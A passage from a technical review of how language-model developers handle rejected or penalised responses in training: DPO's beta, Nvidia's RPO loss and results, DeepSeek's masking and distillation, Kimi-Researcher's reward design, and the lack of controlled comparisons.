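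DPO's push also fades more slowly when $\beta$ is small. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ falls to 0.12 at a margin of 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only at a margin of 2,000 when $\beta$ is 0.001. The slower fading may have contributed to the over-fitting. *WildTrace* (2026) reran the DPO stage of OLMo 3 with a much larger $\beta$ of 5. In ordinary DPO, that value would bring the factor down to 0.12 at a margin of 0.4.

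Nvidia had another objection to DPO, which is that the loss ignores how much worse the rejected response is. Some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, yet DPO kept widening the gap and made the model "unlearn" good text. Meta had dealt with close pairs by discarding them, whereas Nvidia changed the loss. Its reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) uses the reward model's scores to set a target for each pair:

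$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(\beta m)} + (1-\sigma(b))\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(\beta m)}, \qquad b = \eta\,[r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)].$$

Here $\eta$ is a scaling constant, which Nvidia set to 1. The loss is zero when $\beta m = b$. Differentiating it shows that the push on the margin has strength $\beta(\sigma(b) - \sigma(\beta m))$. DPO has the same push with $\sigma(b)$ replaced by 1, so its target is infinitely far away. For $\beta = 0.1$ the difference is:

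| Gap in reward, b | Factor on the push at the start | Margin at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 40 |
| Any gap, under DPO | 0.50 | Never |

When a rejected response is almost as good as the chosen one, RPO initially pushes against it a tenth as hard as DPO does, and the push reverses if training overshoots the target margin. But RPO still controls only the margin between the two responses, so likelihood displacement remains possible. Nvidia kept the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, with a weight of 0.00001.

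RPO also depends on the reward model's accuracy. On a benchmark category where the two responses are hard to tell apart, Nvidia's reward model picked the better one 87 per cent of the time. A language model acting as judge did so only 54 per cent of the time, so training on its choices would have penalised the better response in almost half of such pairs.

Nvidia published scores after each stage of training:

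| Benchmark | Supervised training | After DPO | After one round of RPO | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 |

DPO changed little, while the first round of RPO raised IFEval by 16.5 points. But the RPO stage started from the DPO model and used 300,000 pairs instead of 160,000, with a looser filter on the chosen responses. Nvidia did not rerun DPO on the larger dataset, so the gain could come from the data as easily as from the loss. HumanEval fell to 68.3 in the second round before recovering, so the later rounds did not bring the steady improvement Nvidia describes.

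### Outdated negative samples in DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek uses GRPO. The objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) does not treat penalised responses specially, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds a mask that removes some of them.

DeepSeek generates a large batch of responses and splits it into smaller batches for several updates, so the model has already changed by the later ones. In addition, the software that generates responses can compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. For a response $y$ with advantage $A$ (its reward minus the group average), the mask is

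$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A < 0 \ \text{ and } \ \dfrac{1}{|y|}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\dfrac{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} > \delta,\\[3mm] 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from the generating software and $\delta$ is a threshold. When $M$ is 0, the response contributes no penalty. Responses with above-average scores always stay in.

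GRPO already stops penalising a token once its probability has fallen by more than a set fraction. Suppose that in a wrong solution of 20 tokens, the probability of "twice" has fallen from 0.30 to 0.003 and the other 19 probabilities have not changed. GRPO stops penalising "twice" but still penalises the other tokens, most of which are harmless. The log-ratio of old to new probability averages 0.23 over the 20 tokens, so the mask would stop the penalty on those other tokens too if its threshold were below 0.23.

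DeepSeek's mask uses an average, which makes it much less sensitive to length than the weight that Le Roux and colleagues put on old incorrect responses. In the earlier example of 200 tokens whose probabilities each fall from 0.80 to 0.78, that weight falls almost to zero, while the average in DeepSeek's mask is only 0.025.

DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes and that very off-policy negative samples can mislead it or destabilise training. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Dang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows more generally that the usual token-level objective approximates the reward for whole responses only when the responses are recent and the training and inference software agree. That applies to good and bad responses alike, so it does not explain why DeepSeek masks only the bad ones. DeepSeek reports that the mask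 stabilised some otherwise unstable training, but gives no figures.

Two other changes in V3.2 affect unlikely tokens. DeepSeek excludes the least likely tokens when sampling, so training never rewards or penalises them, and excludes the same tokens when computing the trained model's probabilities. It also corrected its estimate of the KL penalty, which keeps the model near the reference model. For a freshly sampled token that has become 100 times rarer than in the reference model, the correction reduces the strength of the upward push from 99 to 4.6. DeepSeek says the oversized pushes made training noisy and gradually degraded the model's samples.

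### Failed attempts in Kimi-Researcher

Kimi-Researcher, an agent from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, answers questions by searching the web, browsing and running code. The developer reports in *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) that the agent averages 23 reasoning steps and over 200 web addresses per task. Moonshot AI trained it mostly with REINFORCE, using rewards for the final outcome, and this raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, from 8.6 to 26.9 per cent.

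ThakiCloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher*, a third-party summary, lists control of negative samples among the measures that kept training stable, and says it was meant to prevent entropy collapse. A page on the Kimi website lists the same measure. The simplest way to control negative samples would be to discard some of the failed attempts.

This seems to conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose model kept its entropy when they trained it only on incorrect responses, and with *EAPO*, where a larger weight on negative samples raised entropy but made training less stable. The length of Kimi-Researcher's tasks may explain the difference. If an attempt fails after 23 steps, the penalty covers every step, including the good ones. When most attempts fail, the penalties give little information about which actions were mistakes, so they act much like random changes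 to the logits, which can lower entropy even if they cancel on average.

Moonshot's reward design may also have made penalties stronger than rewards. To encourage short solutions, Moonshot multiplies the reward at step $i$ of a successful $T$-step attempt by $\gamma^{T-i}$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, the first step of a successful 23-step attempt would receive only 0.32 of the reward. If failed attempts had a reward of −1 at every step, the penalty on the first step would be about three times as large as the reward.

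Moonshot reports that, in an ablation, its system for discarding old documents from the agent's context let the agent take 30 per cent more steps. The rise to 26.9 per cent comes from the whole recipe, so it does not measure the effect of controlling negative samples.

### Distillation in DeepSeek-V4

In 2026 DeepSeek changed how it combines skills from different kinds of training. According to DeepSeek's description of V4, the company first trains separate experts in different domains with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, so rejected responses still affect training at this stage. It then merges the experts by on-policy distillation. A single student model writes responses, the experts, as teachers, compute their probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards theirs. The *DeepSeek V4* report mentions more than ten teachers.

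One version of on-policy distillation takes less compute because it uses only the token that the student sampled. If the student gives that token probability $p$ and the teacher gives it $q$, training multiplies the gradient of the student's log-probability by $\log(q/p)$. When $p$ is greater than $q$, this weight is negative and the update penalises the token, as negated NLL does. DeepSeek considers this version too noisy and often unstable, so it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

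The example with four possible answers shows where the noise comes from. Suppose the teacher gives 72 a probability of 0.85 and the other answers 0.05 each. One step of size 1 has these effects:

| Update | 96 | 24 | 72 (correct) | 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Sampled token is 96 | 0.255 | 0.534 | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Sampled token is 24 | 0.865 | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.030 |
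| Sampled token is 72 | 0.159 | 0.140 | 0.658 | 0.043 |
| All tokens compared | 0.448 | 0.308 | 0.178 | 0.066 |

Both versions change the logits by the same amount on average over many samples. But a single penalty on 96 moves most of the lost probability to 24, and a single penalty on 24 moves it back. When all tokens are compared, each update also pushes up the probability of 72.

The full comparison takes a lot of computing resources when the vocabulary is large, so DeepSeek stores only each teacher's final hidden vectors and recomputes the logits from them during training. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a less demanding method in the SWIFT training software that uses only the teacher's most likely tokens. DeepSeek cites gradient stability as its reason for using the full comparison but gives no scores for the reduced version.

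### Missing comparisons

Testing any of these changes in isolation would require repeating a training stage with only that setting altered. This is expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and a developer whose run has become stable has little reason to make it unstable again. The reports are therefore better evidence that a problem occurred than that a particular change solved it.

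Developers also tend to publish the changes they kept. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes that have no real effect, and benchmark scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-looking change will appear to raise the score by about 1.9 points on average. Reports seldom describe failed changes, though doing so would help readers judge such gains. The Instella developers, who published their failed DPO run, are an exception.

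Developers of closed models rarely disclose the loss functions they train with, so some of the strongest models are missing from this evidence. In DeepSeek's own tests, for example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, while the most capable version of DeepSeek's V4 scored 57.9 per cent.
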